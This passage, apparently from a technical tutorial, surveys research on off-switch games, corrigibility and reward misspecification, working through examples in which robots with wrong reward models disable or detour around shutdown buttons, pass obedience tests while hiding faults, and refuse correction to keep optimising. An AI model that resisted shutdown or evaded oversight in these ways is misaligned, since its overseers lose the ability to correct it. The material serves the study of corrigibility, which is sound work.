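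$$(1-\varepsilon)\,H \;>\; \varepsilon\,B$$

The left side is the harm her veto would prevent, and the right side is the benefit her mistakes would destroy. To prefer waiting to switching itself off, the robot also needs (1 − ε)B to exceed εH, which is easily true of a plan it likes. If the possible benefit and the possible harm are the same size, the first condition holds only if ε is smaller than the robot's probability that the plan is bad, so the robot waits only for someone it expects to make fewer mistakes than it does.

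Suppose the robot is 99% sure that the plan is worth 1 and assigns a 1% chance to −1. It believes that the mother errs 5% of the time. Then B is 0.99 and H is 0.01. Acting is worth 0.98, while waiting is worth 0.95 × 0.99 − 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.94, so the robot bypasses the switch for an expected gain of 0.04.

Now suppose that the plan's true value is −10, because it breaks a vase that none of the robot's hypotheses includes. Acting does the family 10 units of harm. Waiting would have reduced the expected harm to 0.5, since the mother would have stopped the plan 95% of the time. The robot compared its options using only its hypotheses, so it would have acted even if the plan's true value had been −10,000. If its 1% hypothesis had put the value at −10, the robot would have waited, because waiting would have prevented 0.095 of expected harm and lost only 0.0495 of expected benefit. Any value below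 about −5.2 in that hypothesis would have led it to wait.

A more realistic model of human mistakes does not help here. A noisily rational human errs less often when more is at stake. If β is about 0.34, the mother errs 5% of the time when a plan is worth 1 or −1, but she would approve a plan worth −10 less than once in a trillion times. The robot considers only the values 1 and −1, so it still expects her to err 5% of the time and bypasses her, even when the plan is worth −10 and she would almost certainly be right.

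Even a robot that waited would learn little from her answer. If it saw her reach for the switch, its probability that the plan is bad would rise by Bayes' rule from 1% to only 16%, and it would still expect a reward of 0.68 from going ahead. This makes no difference in the off-switch game, where her decision is final once the robot has chosen to wait, but a robot that could still reconsider would overrule her.

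Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked out the noisily rational case for a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here π(U) is the probability that the human allows a plan worth U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that she overrules what the robot would have done by itself. The second term is the value her corrections would lose if they were random. The first term offsets this loss, and it grows with the variance of the robot's belief about U and with how strongly her choices depend on U. The paper's example of a machine that should not wait for a human's decision is a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, because the car has little uncertainty about what to do and the toddler is a poor judge of its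 driving.

A robot made as unsure as possible would not be much use. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the average value to the human was highest when the robot's uncertainty matched what the evidence justified. Extra uncertainty reduced this value more when the robot had more actions to choose from. They therefore advise designers to represent uncertainty accurately, and they leave the effects of a misspecified model to later work.

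*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions that the robot's beliefs are normally distributed and that the human is noisily rational. It shows that, for any beliefs about the plan and the human's irrationality, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. All five describe the robot's beliefs, so they can be far from the truth without the robot noticing.

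### One wrong sign

In Carey's example, a reward function with a wrong sign can do as much damage as one that leaves out a vase. In Carey's games, the human recommends an action at each step, and the robot decides whether to take it. The robot assumes that the human recommends the best action more than 99% of the time and a random one otherwise.

The first game has no off switch. The robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth 2 in half of all games and −50 in the other half. The human knows the value of θ, but the robot knows only the odds. The robot has the right formula for the risky action in 90% of games, but in the other 10% it uses 2 + 52θ. It assigns no probability to such an error.

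A robot with the right formula follows the human's recommendation because it reveals θ. A robot with the wrong formula calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the human recommends. This is harmless if θ is 0, because the two formulas agree and the true reward is among the robot's hypotheses. If θ is 1, the true reward is missing from those hypotheses and the human loses 50.

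The two formulas are chosen independently of θ, so the disaster happens in 10% × 50% = 5% of games and lowers the average by 2.5. The other games can add at most 1.45, from a reward of 2 in half of all games and a reward of 1 in another 45%, so even with the best possible recommendations the average is −1.05.

The second game adds a shutdown button. After the robot has started the risky action, but before the damage is done, the human can order it to shut down for a reward of 0. If θ is 1, she gives the order. The faulty robot carries on because 0 is less than both 2 and 54, so the 5% of games still end at −50. Its expected harm H is zero, so no positive ε satisfies the condition for waiting.

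This is consistent with the theorem about the off-switch game and the later theorem by Milli and colleagues that a robot's disobedience does no harm on average. Carey points out that such theorems require the robot to have the correct posterior over θ. The faulty robot's posterior is wrong and does not approach the truth as the robot sees more recommendations.

Hard-coding the shutdown, as in the third game, works better. The robot obeys a shutdown order without evaluating it but makes every other decision as before. The human can now recommend the safe action and order a shutdown if the robot takes the risky one anyway. A robot with the right formula earns 1 and a faulty robot earns 0, for an average of 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The human can raise the average to 1.45 by recommending the risky action and leaving the button alone whenever θ is 0.

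The fourth game gives the robot a path to the risky outcome that avoids the place where the button works. The faulty robot knows it would have to obey a shutdown order. It also thinks shutdown is worse than either value of the risky action, so the human could only order it by mistake. The chance of a mistaken order is under 1%, but the robot takes the detour because doing so loses no reward. The 5% of games again end at −50, and the average is negative whatever the human does.

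A hard-coded button therefore protects people from a wrong reward model only while the robot cannot bypass the button. A real robot might bypass it by disabling it or by building a second machine without one.

### Paying a robot to accept shutdown

The designer can give the robot extra reward for shutting down, so that it has no reason to avoid the button. If this reward is large, the faulty robot shuts down, but so does the robot with the right formula, because it receives the same reward. The human then gets 0 in every game, the same as if she had no robot.

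A subtler scheme, *utility indifference*, comes from a 2010 report by Stuart Armstrong. It compensates the robot for shutdown with the reward it would have expected from continuing. Carey tries a simple version, which calculates the compensation when the robot reaches the button. If the detour gives the robot slightly less reward than the direct path, the robot takes the direct path and accepts the shutdown, and the human can again end up better off. If the detour gives slightly more, the robot takes it and the −50 outcome returns. Carey suggests that the robot might find another use for the button's parts or computing resources, which would be enough to make the detour more rewarding.

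The designer could instead set the reward so that the robot is indifferent between shutting down and the best detour. The robot would then have no preferred action in many situations. If the human broke the ties, the robot would defer whenever its actions affect the chance of shutdown, and there would be little point in letting it act on its own. Carey does not solve this problem.

A later variant, *causal indifference*, rewards the agent as if someone had set the shutdown instruction from outside, so the agent gains nothing by influencing it. According to *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), this gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building helpers that would resist it, but no reason to keep the human properly informed.

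Checking the robot's predictions does not reliably catch the error either. Milli and colleagues proposed that the robot obey for a trial period, then act on its own only if its model has predicted the human's orders well. Carey describes a robot that treats a good action and a bad one as the same action. The human chooses the good action every time, so the robot's predictions appear perfect, and it then performs the bad action for as long as it runs. If the good action was to shut down, the robot ignores shutdown orders permanently.

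Carey proposes a small shutdown module whose code engineers can verify separately. The rest of the system would need a slight incentive to keep the module and no incentive to remove or damage it, even if the system's prior, reward function and list of actions contained serious errors. Carey thinks such a system is feasible within an assistance game but does not construct one.

Carey and Everitt define an agent as *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions. First, it shuts down whenever the human asks. Second, it ensures that she is *vigilant*, meaning that she asks whenever she has reason to expect a worse result from letting it continue. Third, shutting it down never leaves her with an expected utility below 0, so the agent can't make itself indispensable. They proved that such an agent gives the human an expected utility of at least 0. If continuing would be worse than stopping,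 she asks and the agent stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping, which has an expected utility of at least 0 by the third condition.

The proof concerns the agent's behaviour and the human's real utility, not the agent's beliefs. An agent that met the definition would therefore be safe in this sense even with a misspecified hypothesis space. Building such an agent is a separate problem, and Carey and Everitt concluded in 2023 that no known algorithm gave a system an incentive to accept correction across a plausible range of toy examples.

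### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the robot can learn about its plan only from the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call this an important limitation, because a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide whether to carry out the plan.

The earlier plan was worth 10 with probability 80% and −30 with probability 20%. If the mother errs 5% of the time, waiting for her is worth 0.95 × 8 − 0.05 × 6 = 7.3. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, lose 0.5 finding out for certain whether the plan is good, and go ahead only if it is. This is worth 8 − 0.5 = 7.5, so a robot with this option disables the switch.

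The *problem of fully updated deference* generalises this objection. Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute raised it against reward uncertainty as a source of deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that considers three hypotheses equally likely: people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The AI starts making blue paperclips, and when a programmer reaches for the off switch, it concludes that blue was wrong. It could then pick one of the other two, with a 50% chance of being right, or split production evenly between them, for half the possible value. If it lets the programmer switch it off, people will go on to pursue what they really want. As long as that achieves more than 50% of the possible value by the AI's own measure, shutting down is the better choice. With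 thousands of hypotheses left, the required percentage would be tiny.

But the AI can also refuse to shut down, collect evidence until it knows which hypothesis is right, and then fully optimize the reward that hypothesis describes. This beats shutting down whenever the AI expects to learn the answer and to be better than people at acting on it. An AI that foresees this has a reason to protect itself even while it is still uncertain.

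One part of the objection applies even when the robot's hypotheses include the true reward. Uncertainty makes a robot defer only while it can learn something from the human's decision that it cannot learn more easily some other way. As the robot learns, H shrinks, and eventually even a small ε outweighs it. In this case, though, the family seems to have little reason to object, because the robot that disabled the switch in the example above earned them 7.5 on average, compared with the 7.3 it could have earned otherwise.

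The disaster requires misspecification, or at least hypotheses that no available evidence can distinguish. Suppose the robot has two hypotheses about the plan, which differ only in whether the plan will scratch the floor. The robot investigates, finds that the floor is safe, and becomes certain that the plan is worth 10. In fact, the plan will break the vase and is worth −30. When the mother tries to stop the robot, it can only explain her behaviour as a mistake.

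The blog post also includes a short exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell, who defends reward uncertainty. Russell mainly replies that nobody should give the AI such a narrow prior. An AI can become certain of a terrible reward only if its designers gave every better reward probability zero. An AI that starts with a weak, broad prior and converges gradually would act cautiously and ask permission as it learns. If the prior excluded the true reward but included one that gave people 99.9% of the value they could have had, people would probably still be far better off than without the AI.

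Yudkowsky answers that the AI does not need to be certain. It stops exploring once gathering more evidence is no longer worthwhile, and then maximises the average over its remaining uncertainty. He expects that average to be very far from human values for any learning rule people currently know how to write. The AI would not let anyone fix a flaw in its rule, though it would not need correcting if the rule were perfect.

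Russell's 99.9% measures how good the outcome is when the AI maximises the nearly correct reward. Checking a reward against human behaviour doesn't assure a designer of such an outcome, because a reward can match everything a family does with its boxes and still leave out the vase. Yudkowsky's pessimism about every known rule is also a forecast that no theorem in these games supports. The post takes neither side and traces the disagreement to whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody can correct.

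Russell also asks what is wrong with an AI that does nothing except keep observing. If observing might do harm, for example by using scarce resources, the AI has a reason to ask first, as in the off-switch game. This again depends on the hypothesis space. If the family minds having a robot watch them and none of the robot's hypotheses includes privacy, the robot will treat watching them as harmless and see no need to ask.

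Shutting down may be worth more than it is in these examples. The family could repair the robot and start it again, so the alternative to its plan might be a better plan from the repaired robot. But a robot with the wrong reward would judge the repaired robot by that reward and could conclude that the repair had made it worse.

A designer might also reserve some probability for the possibility that every listed hypothesis is wrong. In the earlier example, suppose the robot gives 99% to the plan being worth 1 and reserves 1% for "none of these", with an assumed value of −10. It then waits for the mother even if she errs 5% of the time. But the designer has to invent both the 1% and the −10, and has to keep ordinary learning from lowering the reserved probability, because at 0.5% the robot acts without her.

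Carey doubts that a broad prior is enough on its own. Reasoning over every possible world and every possible set of values is computationally intractable, so designers will have to use approximations. Those would need to be free of bugs and cover everything that might ever matter, which is a demanding requirement for the part of the system meant to make mistakes survivable.

### What the newer games assume about the prior

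*The Veto Variable* (2026) states three conditions that deference requires in the off-switch game. The agent must have calibrated uncertainty about its objective, see the human's interventions as reasonably rational signals of that objective, and have no better way to get the same information. Most recent work varies the human's rationality or what each side knows, but usually keeps the assumption of calibrated uncertainty.

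In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025), the human first sends the robot a set of past choices, such as which of two risottos she preferred when they differed in the amount of butter. The robot fits a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over curves, to her preferences. It then proposes a new recipe and decides whether to wait for her approval. If she is fallible, waiting is sometimes optimal for a robot that is uncertain, but never for one that keeps only a single best guess, even if that guess is wrong.

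Benavoli and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations, each with 30 noisy preferences. A robot that used only its best guess, as an ordinary neural network would, never deferred. Three robots that represented their uncertainty in different ways did defer, and their decisions were broadly similar. The simulations also drew the human's true preferences from a Gaussian process, so they did not test a robot whose prior excluded those preferences. The theory also assumes that the human and the robot both know the prior. Benavoli and colleagues say this is unlikely in real applications and leave the effect of the prior to future work.

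The same paper shows that if communication reduces the reward by any amount, a robot without uncertainty always disables the switch, even if the human is perfectly rational. When communication doesn't reduce the reward, such a robot is indifferent between disabling the switch and leaving it on.

In a follow-up paper, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) showed that forced choices can produce apparent mistakes that have little to do with human weakness. Training methods for language models often ask people which of two answers is better and do not let them say that the answers are incomparable. Someone who has to choose anyway may pick one today and the other tomorrow. The robot sees the reversals, concludes that she is unreliable, and has less reason to wait for her. Their solution for shutdown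 gives the shutdown instruction absolute priority over the task.

A human can also be perfectly rational and still lack information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether its code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code earns 0.

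| Operating system | Running legacy code earns | Running modern code earns |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, she says no on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and yes on version 2.0, where it is worth 2 on average. The overall average is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern, the possible results are 3, −1, 0 and 5, which average 7/4. In the best joint strategy, the AI therefore always runs legacy code without asking her.

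Garber and colleagues proved that the AI can always defer without loss if the human knows everything it knows. If the human knows only part of it, giving the human more information or the AI less can, counterintuitively, make the AI defer less often. Adding a limited channel for messages between them can have the same effect. The paper assumes that both sides know the structure of the game, including the payoffs and the prior over situations. In this model, the AI is right to bypass the human because its figure of 7/4 is correct. An AI that had left a harm out of the payoff table would bypass the human with the same confidence, even if that were the wrong decision.

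Two other papers replace the off switch with a general choice between acting and asking. *The Oversight Game* (2025) includes the off-switch game as a special case, but the AI's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned. The AI needs no prior over what the human wants, so whether it asks in the right places depends on those rewards. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) gives both sides private information and penalizes both asking and overseeing. The human chooses her correction by updating a prior over what the AI might know. In the paper's version of the off-switch game, the AI's best strategy is never to ask when her correction would add nothing. A robot with no hypothesis about vases would treat the vase case as one of those situations.

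Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025), in *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, studied two robots that can each ask for supervision. The robots are unsure which of two games they are playing, and they estimate how often the human chooses rationally. The researchers mapped the beliefs under which both robots ask for supervision, and they suggest that designers give robots beliefs from that region. Oddly, when the robots might have conflicting interests, one of them can ask more readily as the human becomes less rational. The analysis assumes that the real game is one of the two the robots consider.

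*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* comes closest to repairing a bad prior. In its block-building game, one possible goal needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. A human who puts a block at the side is doing the only sensible thing under the first goal and one of two sensible things under the second. If the robot initially gave the first goal probability b, Bayes' rule raises that to

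$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}$$

If b is below one third, the result stays below one half however rational the human is, so the human cannot correct a robot that starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong goal.

The paper's remedy is to have the robot assume that the human chooses her move with the robot's response in mind. If she wanted one block on top, she would put it there herself, because that move rules out the other goal. So when she puts a block at the side, the robot concludes that she wants both at the side. If she is fully rational, a single move is enough to lead the robot to the right conclusion, as long as its prior gives her true goal some probability above zero, however small.

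The starting probability must be above zero, and both players must know the prior. If the human wants a shape that is not on the robot's list, the robot still treats her next block, at the side or on top, as a deliberate signal for one of the two listed shapes. It becomes certain of a wrong goal after one move, whereas the simpler robot would have kept some doubt after a block at the side.

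## A simulated robot that takes orders with features missing

The shutdown games contain only a decision or two, so the robot has little chance to learn from the human. Milli and colleagues studied a longer relationship, in which she gives the robot one order after another. At each step she orders an action, and the robot then takes whichever action it prefers. Her orders do not change the world directly, but they tell the robot something about what she wants. She and the robot share a reward, which is a weighted sum of features:

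$$R(s,a) = \theta \cdot \phi(s,a) = \sum_i \theta_i\,\phi_i(s,a)$$

The number φ_i(s, a) is action a's score on feature i in situation s, for example how fast the action is or how clean it leaves the rug. The weight θ_i is how much the person giving orders cares about that feature. She knows the weights and the robot doesn't. Each situation is independent of the ones before it, so the robot gains nothing by experimenting.

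Let o_n be her order at step n and a_n the action the robot takes. Milli's team measured

$$\mathcal{O}_n = P(a_n = o_n), \qquad \Delta_n = \mathbb{E}\big[R(s_n,a_n) - R(s_n,o_n)\big]$$

The robot's *obedience*, O_n, is the probability that it does what its user ordered. Its *autonomy advantage*, Δ_n, is how much more reward its choice earns on average than the user's order would have. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero, so only a robot that sometimes disobeys can have a positive advantage. The idea of disobeying users for their own good goes back to at least 1970, when "Do What I Mean" software corrected programmers' errors by guessing their intent. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) defends the idea and describes levels of autonomy, from agents that only obey to agents that set and revise their own goals.

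### Why disobedience pays when the model is right

In the earlier example, a robot delivers boxes to the hall or the study. If the mother prefers the hall by 1 and is noisily rational with β = 2, she names the hall in 62% of her orders. An obedient robot therefore takes 38% of the boxes to the wrong room. A robot that learns from her orders eventually becomes sure that she prefers the hall and takes every box there. Its obedience falls to 62%, and its advantage over the obedient robot rises to 0.38 per box.

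Milli and colleagues proved that this holds in general for a robot with the correct posterior. Because the reward is a weighted sum, the robot only needs the average weights under its posterior to find the action with the highest expected reward. Her order is one of the available actions, so the robot's choice has an expected reward at least as high as the order's, and the advantage is never negative. It is zero at every step only if the robot always obeys, which is the best policy only if she never makes a mistake.

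Unreliable people can gain more from such a robot in the long run, but it learns more slowly from their orders. As the robot's estimate of the weights approaches the truth, its advantage approaches the largest possible value, and it obeys only the orders that were right.

The proof compares two expected rewards that the robot has calculated with its posterior. They match the real averages only if the robot's prior describes where her weights came from and its model of her describes how she gives orders. If the robot lacks a feature m, the true difference between its choice a and her order o has two parts:

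$$R(a) - R(o) = \theta_v\cdot\big[\phi_v(a)-\phi_v(o)\big] + \theta_m\big[\phi_m(a)-\phi_m(o)\big]$$

The subscript v marks the features the robot can see. The robot picks a to maximize the visible part. The missing part tends to be negative, because she chose o partly for its score on feature m, while the robot ignored that score.

Suppose now that the mother never makes mistakes, but on 38% of days a vase stands where the boxes go in the hall. On those days the hall is worth 9 less than the study instead of 1 more, so she names the study. The robot has no feature for the vase and still assumes β = 2. She still names the hall in 62% of her orders, and the robot again takes every box there. Its obedience is still 62%, but its advantage is now about −3.4 per box. A robot with a feature for the vase would have noticed that she named the study only on days with the vase.

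The proof that the robot's estimate approaches the truth also no longer applies, because it requires a prior that gives the true weights some probability. Giving the robot more orders therefore doesn't restore the advantage.

### Orders that no hypothesis can explain

Some orders have no effect on the robot's choice, however often she repeats them. Milli and colleagues give an example with two features and three actions, which score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). If w is the sum of the two weights, the actions are worth −w, 0 and w. The third action is best when w is positive, and the first when w is negative. All three tie when w is zero, so no weights make the middle action the single best choice. An order for the middle action is *dominated*, and a robot that acts on an estimate of the weights will not follow it.

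Suppose a third feature, which the robot lacks, records whether the vase survives, and only the middle action spares it. With that feature included, the true values of the three actions are −1, 10 and 1. A human with β = 2 would order the middle action almost every time and the third about 1% of the time. Suppose she orders the middle action 99 times and the third once. The weights that make these orders most probable have w of about 0.03, so the robot takes the third action, expecting to gain 0.03 but actually losing 9. More orders for the middle action bring w closer to zero but never all the way, so the robot keeps taking the third action and breaking vases.

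The robot's model fits her orders poorly. With w near zero, it gives each order for the middle action a probability of about one third, yet she gives that order 99% of the time. But the robot uses the model only to rank the actions, and the ranking doesn't depend on how well the model fits.

### Taking features away and adding irrelevant ones

Milli and colleagues simulated a human choosing among 10 actions, each scored on 10 features, to see how often such errors matter. They drew each weight and feature score at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and set β to 2. The robot used the *maximum-likelihood estimate*, the set of weights that makes the human's orders so far most probable, without taking any prior into account. They then either hid some of the 10 features from the robot or added as many as 10 irrelevant ones.

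A robot with missing features obeyed less than it should have, and its autonomy advantage could be negative, meaning the human would have been better off with a blindly obedient robot. A robot with irrelevant features obeyed more than it would have with the correct model, but still reached the full advantage in the long run.

*The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes how these effects change over time. At the start, missing features made the robot too disobedient, while extra features made no difference. After 10 steps, both errors reduced the reward. Extra features did so because the robot obeyed mistaken orders that it could have detected. After 100 steps, the loss from extra features had disappeared, but the robot with missing features never recovered and kept correcting orders that were right.

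The long-run size of the loss can be calculated from the simulation's settings. The hidden features are independent of the visible ones, so they look to the robot like extra noise in her orders. With enough orders, it still learns the right proportions between the visible features' weights and picks the action with the best visible score. The best of ten random scores averages 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so with all ten features the robot earns about 4.7 per step, while following her orders earns about 3.3.

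| Features the robot can see, out of 10 | Long-run autonomy advantage per step |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 0.9 |
| 6 | 0.3 |
| 5 | −0.1 |
| 3 | −0.9 |
| 1 | −2.1 |

On average, the robot can lack four of the ten features and still do better than by following her orders, and the loss grows gradually as more features go missing. This result is milder than the vase examples suggest, partly because her orders in the simulation are fairly noisy. With β = 10, they would be worth so little that a robot with a complete model would have an advantage of about 3.9. But a perfectly rational human would lose from any missing feature she cared about.

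All ten weights also come from the same distribution, so no single feature is likely to matter far more than the rest. If the robot sees nine features with typical weights and the hidden one has a weight of 6, her orders earn about twice as much as the robot's choices. A larger hidden weight makes her orders more valuable but leaves the robot's long-run earnings unchanged, so the loss from omitting one feature has no upper limit.

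### A wrong estimate of how reliable she is

The robot may also have the wrong value for β. Milli and colleagues proved that if the human is noisily rational, this error doesn't change what the maximum-likelihood robot does, because it only rescales the estimated weights and doesn't change how the robot ranks the actions.

The Bayes-optimal robot, which uses the average weights under its posterior, doesn't have this protection, because its prior favors weights of a certain size. Suppose it starts with odds of 4 to 1 that the mother prefers the hall by 1 rather than the study by 1, and she then names the study every time. Each order multiplies the odds on the study by e^(1/β). If the robot believes β is 0.5, it obeys her first order. If it believes β is 2, it takes the first two boxes to the hall and obeys from the third order on. If it believes β is 10, it overrules her first 13 orders. The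 maximum-likelihood robot obeys the first order in all three cases. In general, Hadfield-Menell notes, a Bayes-optimal robot obeys too much if it overrates her reliability and too little if it underrates it.

So the method that is optimal with a correct model is more fragile when one number in that model is wrong. The maximum-likelihood robot is robust because it ignores the overall size of the weights, so it treats a difference of 0.03 between two actions exactly as it would treat a difference of 30. But that size contains useful information. When features are missing, the human's orders look noisier and the estimated weights shrink, as w did in the three-action example. A robot could use this shrinkage as a sign that its model explains people badly, and become less confident. Later researchers built a robot that does this by estimating its confidence from physical corrections.

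Milli and colleagues also acknowledge that real people aren't noisily rational. Their theorem covers a robot that assumes the wrong amount of noise in a person's choices, but not a short-sighted person who walks to the nearby reward.

### Testing the model on first orders

The maximum-likelihood robot also has the useful property of obeying the first order it receives, unless that order is dominated. If any weights make the ordered action best, scaling them up raises the probability of that order until it exceeds that of all the alternatives together. The probability keeps rising as the weights grow, so the researchers cap the size of the weights. The Bayes-optimal robot has no similar guarantee, because its prior can outweigh one order.

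Milli and colleagues based their trial period, which tests for missing features, on this property. The robot obeys all B orders during the trial. For each one, it also works out whether it would have obeyed if that order had been the only one it had ever received. If the fraction it would have obeyed is below 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, the robot concludes that its features are wrong and obeys from then on. Otherwise it starts to act on its own estimate. With a trial of ten orders and ε below 0.1, a single dominated order makes the robot obey permanently.

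With ten trial orders, this robot did better in the simulation than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and just as well when none were. A simpler robot that obeys at random, with a probability that falls to zero over time, would only postpone the losses.

The test can miss serious errors, however, because it depends on dominated orders. Each action can be treated as a point whose coordinates are its feature scores, and an order is undominated if its action is a corner of the shape that the points span. With one visible feature, the points lie on a line and only the two end points are corners, so eight of the ten actions are dominated and the test will usually catch the error. With nine or more features, ten randomly placed points form a *simplex*, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle, and every point is a corner. No order is then dominated, so the robot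 always passes the test, even if the missing tenth feature is the vase and whether its weight is 6 or 6,000.

Carey's robot that cannot tell a good action from a bad one defeats the test in a different way. It checks itself with the same faulty list of actions, so its measured obedience is 100% even though its true obedience after the trial is zero. The mother would notice the problem the first time she compared her order with what the robot did, so a test that relies on her observations could catch this error.

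### Whether to give the robot too many features

Milli and colleagues advise designers to give the robot too many features rather than too few, and to make it err on the side of obedience until its models are better. The simulation supports their preference for extra features, because missing features cause a permanent loss while extra ones only slow the robot's learning for a while. During that time the robot is too obedient, so the person giving orders gets roughly what she asked for. Hadfield-Menell describes such a robot as "ineffective, but aligned".

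Extra features make the robot more obedient because, with more weights to adjust, it can more easily find a combination under which all the person's orders so far were right, including the mistaken ones. It then needs more orders to rule these combinations out. That could be a serious drawback in a home where people rarely give orders, or where each uncorrected mistake does a lot of harm.

The simulated robot with extra features also had all ten real ones. If a designer forgets the vase and adds ten irrelevant features to be safe, the vase is still missing from the robot's features. With enough orders, the robot learns to give the irrelevant features almost no weight and chooses as it would have without them. Until then it obeys more, which helps, but this protection fades as it learns. The advice to add features works only if the longer list happens to include the missing feature or something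 that closely tracks it.

Adding features also weakens the test for missing ones. A robot with five of the real features and five irrelevant ones sees ten scores for each action, so none of the ten actions is ever dominated. It passes the test on every trial even though it lacks half of what she cares about. A robot with only the five real features would sometimes fail. A designer who follows both recommendations would need a different check.

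Features are independent of each other in the simulation, but rarely in a real home. A robot without a vase feature can give the rug some of the vase's weight, as in the earlier example. It then has the wrong weight on the rug and none on the vase.

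## A robot arm corrected for a reason it cannot represent

Physical robots can also put weight on a feature they know when the relevant one is missing. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot arm with seven joints that carries cups around a home. The person beside it pushes the arm down because she wants the cups kept close to the table, but none of the robot's hypotheses includes distance to the table.

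Pushing the arm down also changes other things, such as its distance from a laptop. The standard method for learning from pushes treats every such change as intended:

$$\hat\theta' = \hat\theta - \alpha\,\big[\Phi(x_D) - \Phi(x_R)\big]$$

Here x_R is the path the robot had planned, x_D is the path as deformed by the push, Φ gives the total of each known feature along a path, and α is the step size. The method works with costs, which are rewards with the sign reversed, so the robot raises the weight on any feature that the push reduced. If the push lowers the penalty for being near the laptop by 0.4 and α is 0.5, the weight on avoiding the laptop rises by 0.2, even though the person pushed the arm because of the table.

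*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of the work, describes the reverse case. A person pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance to people. The push also happens to lower the arm, so the robot learns to carry cups closer to the table.

### Making confidence part of the inference

Bobu and colleagues let the robot doubt all its hypotheses at once by treating the human's noise level as another unknown. For a person who guides the arm through a whole path x, their model is

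$$P(x \mid \theta, \beta) = \frac{e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(x)}}{\sum_{\bar x} e^{-\beta\,\theta\cdot\Phi(\bar x)}}$$

The sum runs over the paths she could have chosen. In this section β multiplies the cost, but in the earlier formulas it divided the reward, so its meaning is reversed. A high β now means θ explains her choices well, and β = 0 means they look random.

The robot keeps a joint belief b(θ, β), a probability for every combination of weights and confidence, and updates it by Bayes' rule:

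$$b'(\theta,\beta) \propto P(x \mid \theta,\beta)\,b(\theta,\beta)$$

Multiplying all the weights in θ by ten and dividing β by ten would leave every prediction unchanged. The researchers therefore fix the length of θ at 1, so that β reflects the overall size of the weights, which Milli and colleagues' maximum-likelihood robot did not use.

If no set of weights θ explains the path well, the robot assigns more probability to low values of β. At β = 0, every path is equally likely under every θ, so observing the path doesn't change the robot's belief about θ. At low values above zero, the belief changes only a little.

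Suppose the arm is about to carry a cup over a laptop. The robot has two hypotheses, that the person wants cups kept away from the laptop and that she wants the shortest path. She can steer the arm round the laptop, leave the arm alone, or push it down toward the table, which happens to move the cup partly clear of the laptop. The costs are as follows.

| Hypothesis | Round the laptop | Straight on | Down toward the table |
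|---|---|---|---|
| She wants to avoid the laptop | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| She wants the shortest path | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The robot starts with even odds on the two hypotheses and, independently, even odds on β being 3 or 0.1. She pushes the arm down. With β = 3, this push has probability 0.047 under the laptop hypothesis and 0.002 under the shortest-path hypothesis. With β = 0.1, the probabilities are 0.332 and 0.310.

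A robot that assumes β = 3 uses only the first two numbers, so it becomes 95% sure that she wants to avoid the laptop. A robot that infers β uses all four numbers and assigns a probability of 93% to the low value of β, but only 55% to the laptop hypothesis. If she had steered the arm around the laptop instead, the robot that infers β would have raised the probability of the laptop hypothesis to 81%.

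Low confidence slows the robot's learning of the wrong lesson but doesn't necessarily stop it. If she makes the same downward push 50 times, the probability of the laptop hypothesis reaches 97%, because that hypothesis fits her behaviour slightly better and the lowest β in this example is 0.1, not zero.

### Judging a push by its wasted effort

Bobu and colleagues ran this kind of joint update offline, with 1,500 sampled paths, 19 sets of weights and nine values of β between 0.01 and 100. It is too slow to run while someone is holding the arm. For pushes, they estimate β separately, from how efficiently the person changed the features the robot knows:

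$$\hat\beta = \frac{k}{2\lambda\,\big(\|u\|^2 - \|u^*\|^2\big)}$$

The vector u is her actual push, and u* is the smallest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. The number k is the dimension of the push, which is seven if it has one component per joint, and λ is her assumed aversion to effort. If the robot has a feature for the table, a push straight down is an efficient way to lower the cup, and the estimate is high. If it has a feature only for the laptop, a gentler sideways push would have cleared the laptop just as well, so most of her effort looks wasted and the estimate is low.

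Using recorded pushes whose purpose the researchers knew, the robot converts this estimate into a probability that one of its features explains the push. It then multiplies the standard update by that probability. If the probability is 10%, the weight on avoiding the laptop rises by 0.02 instead of 0.2.

### What the robot inferred from real people

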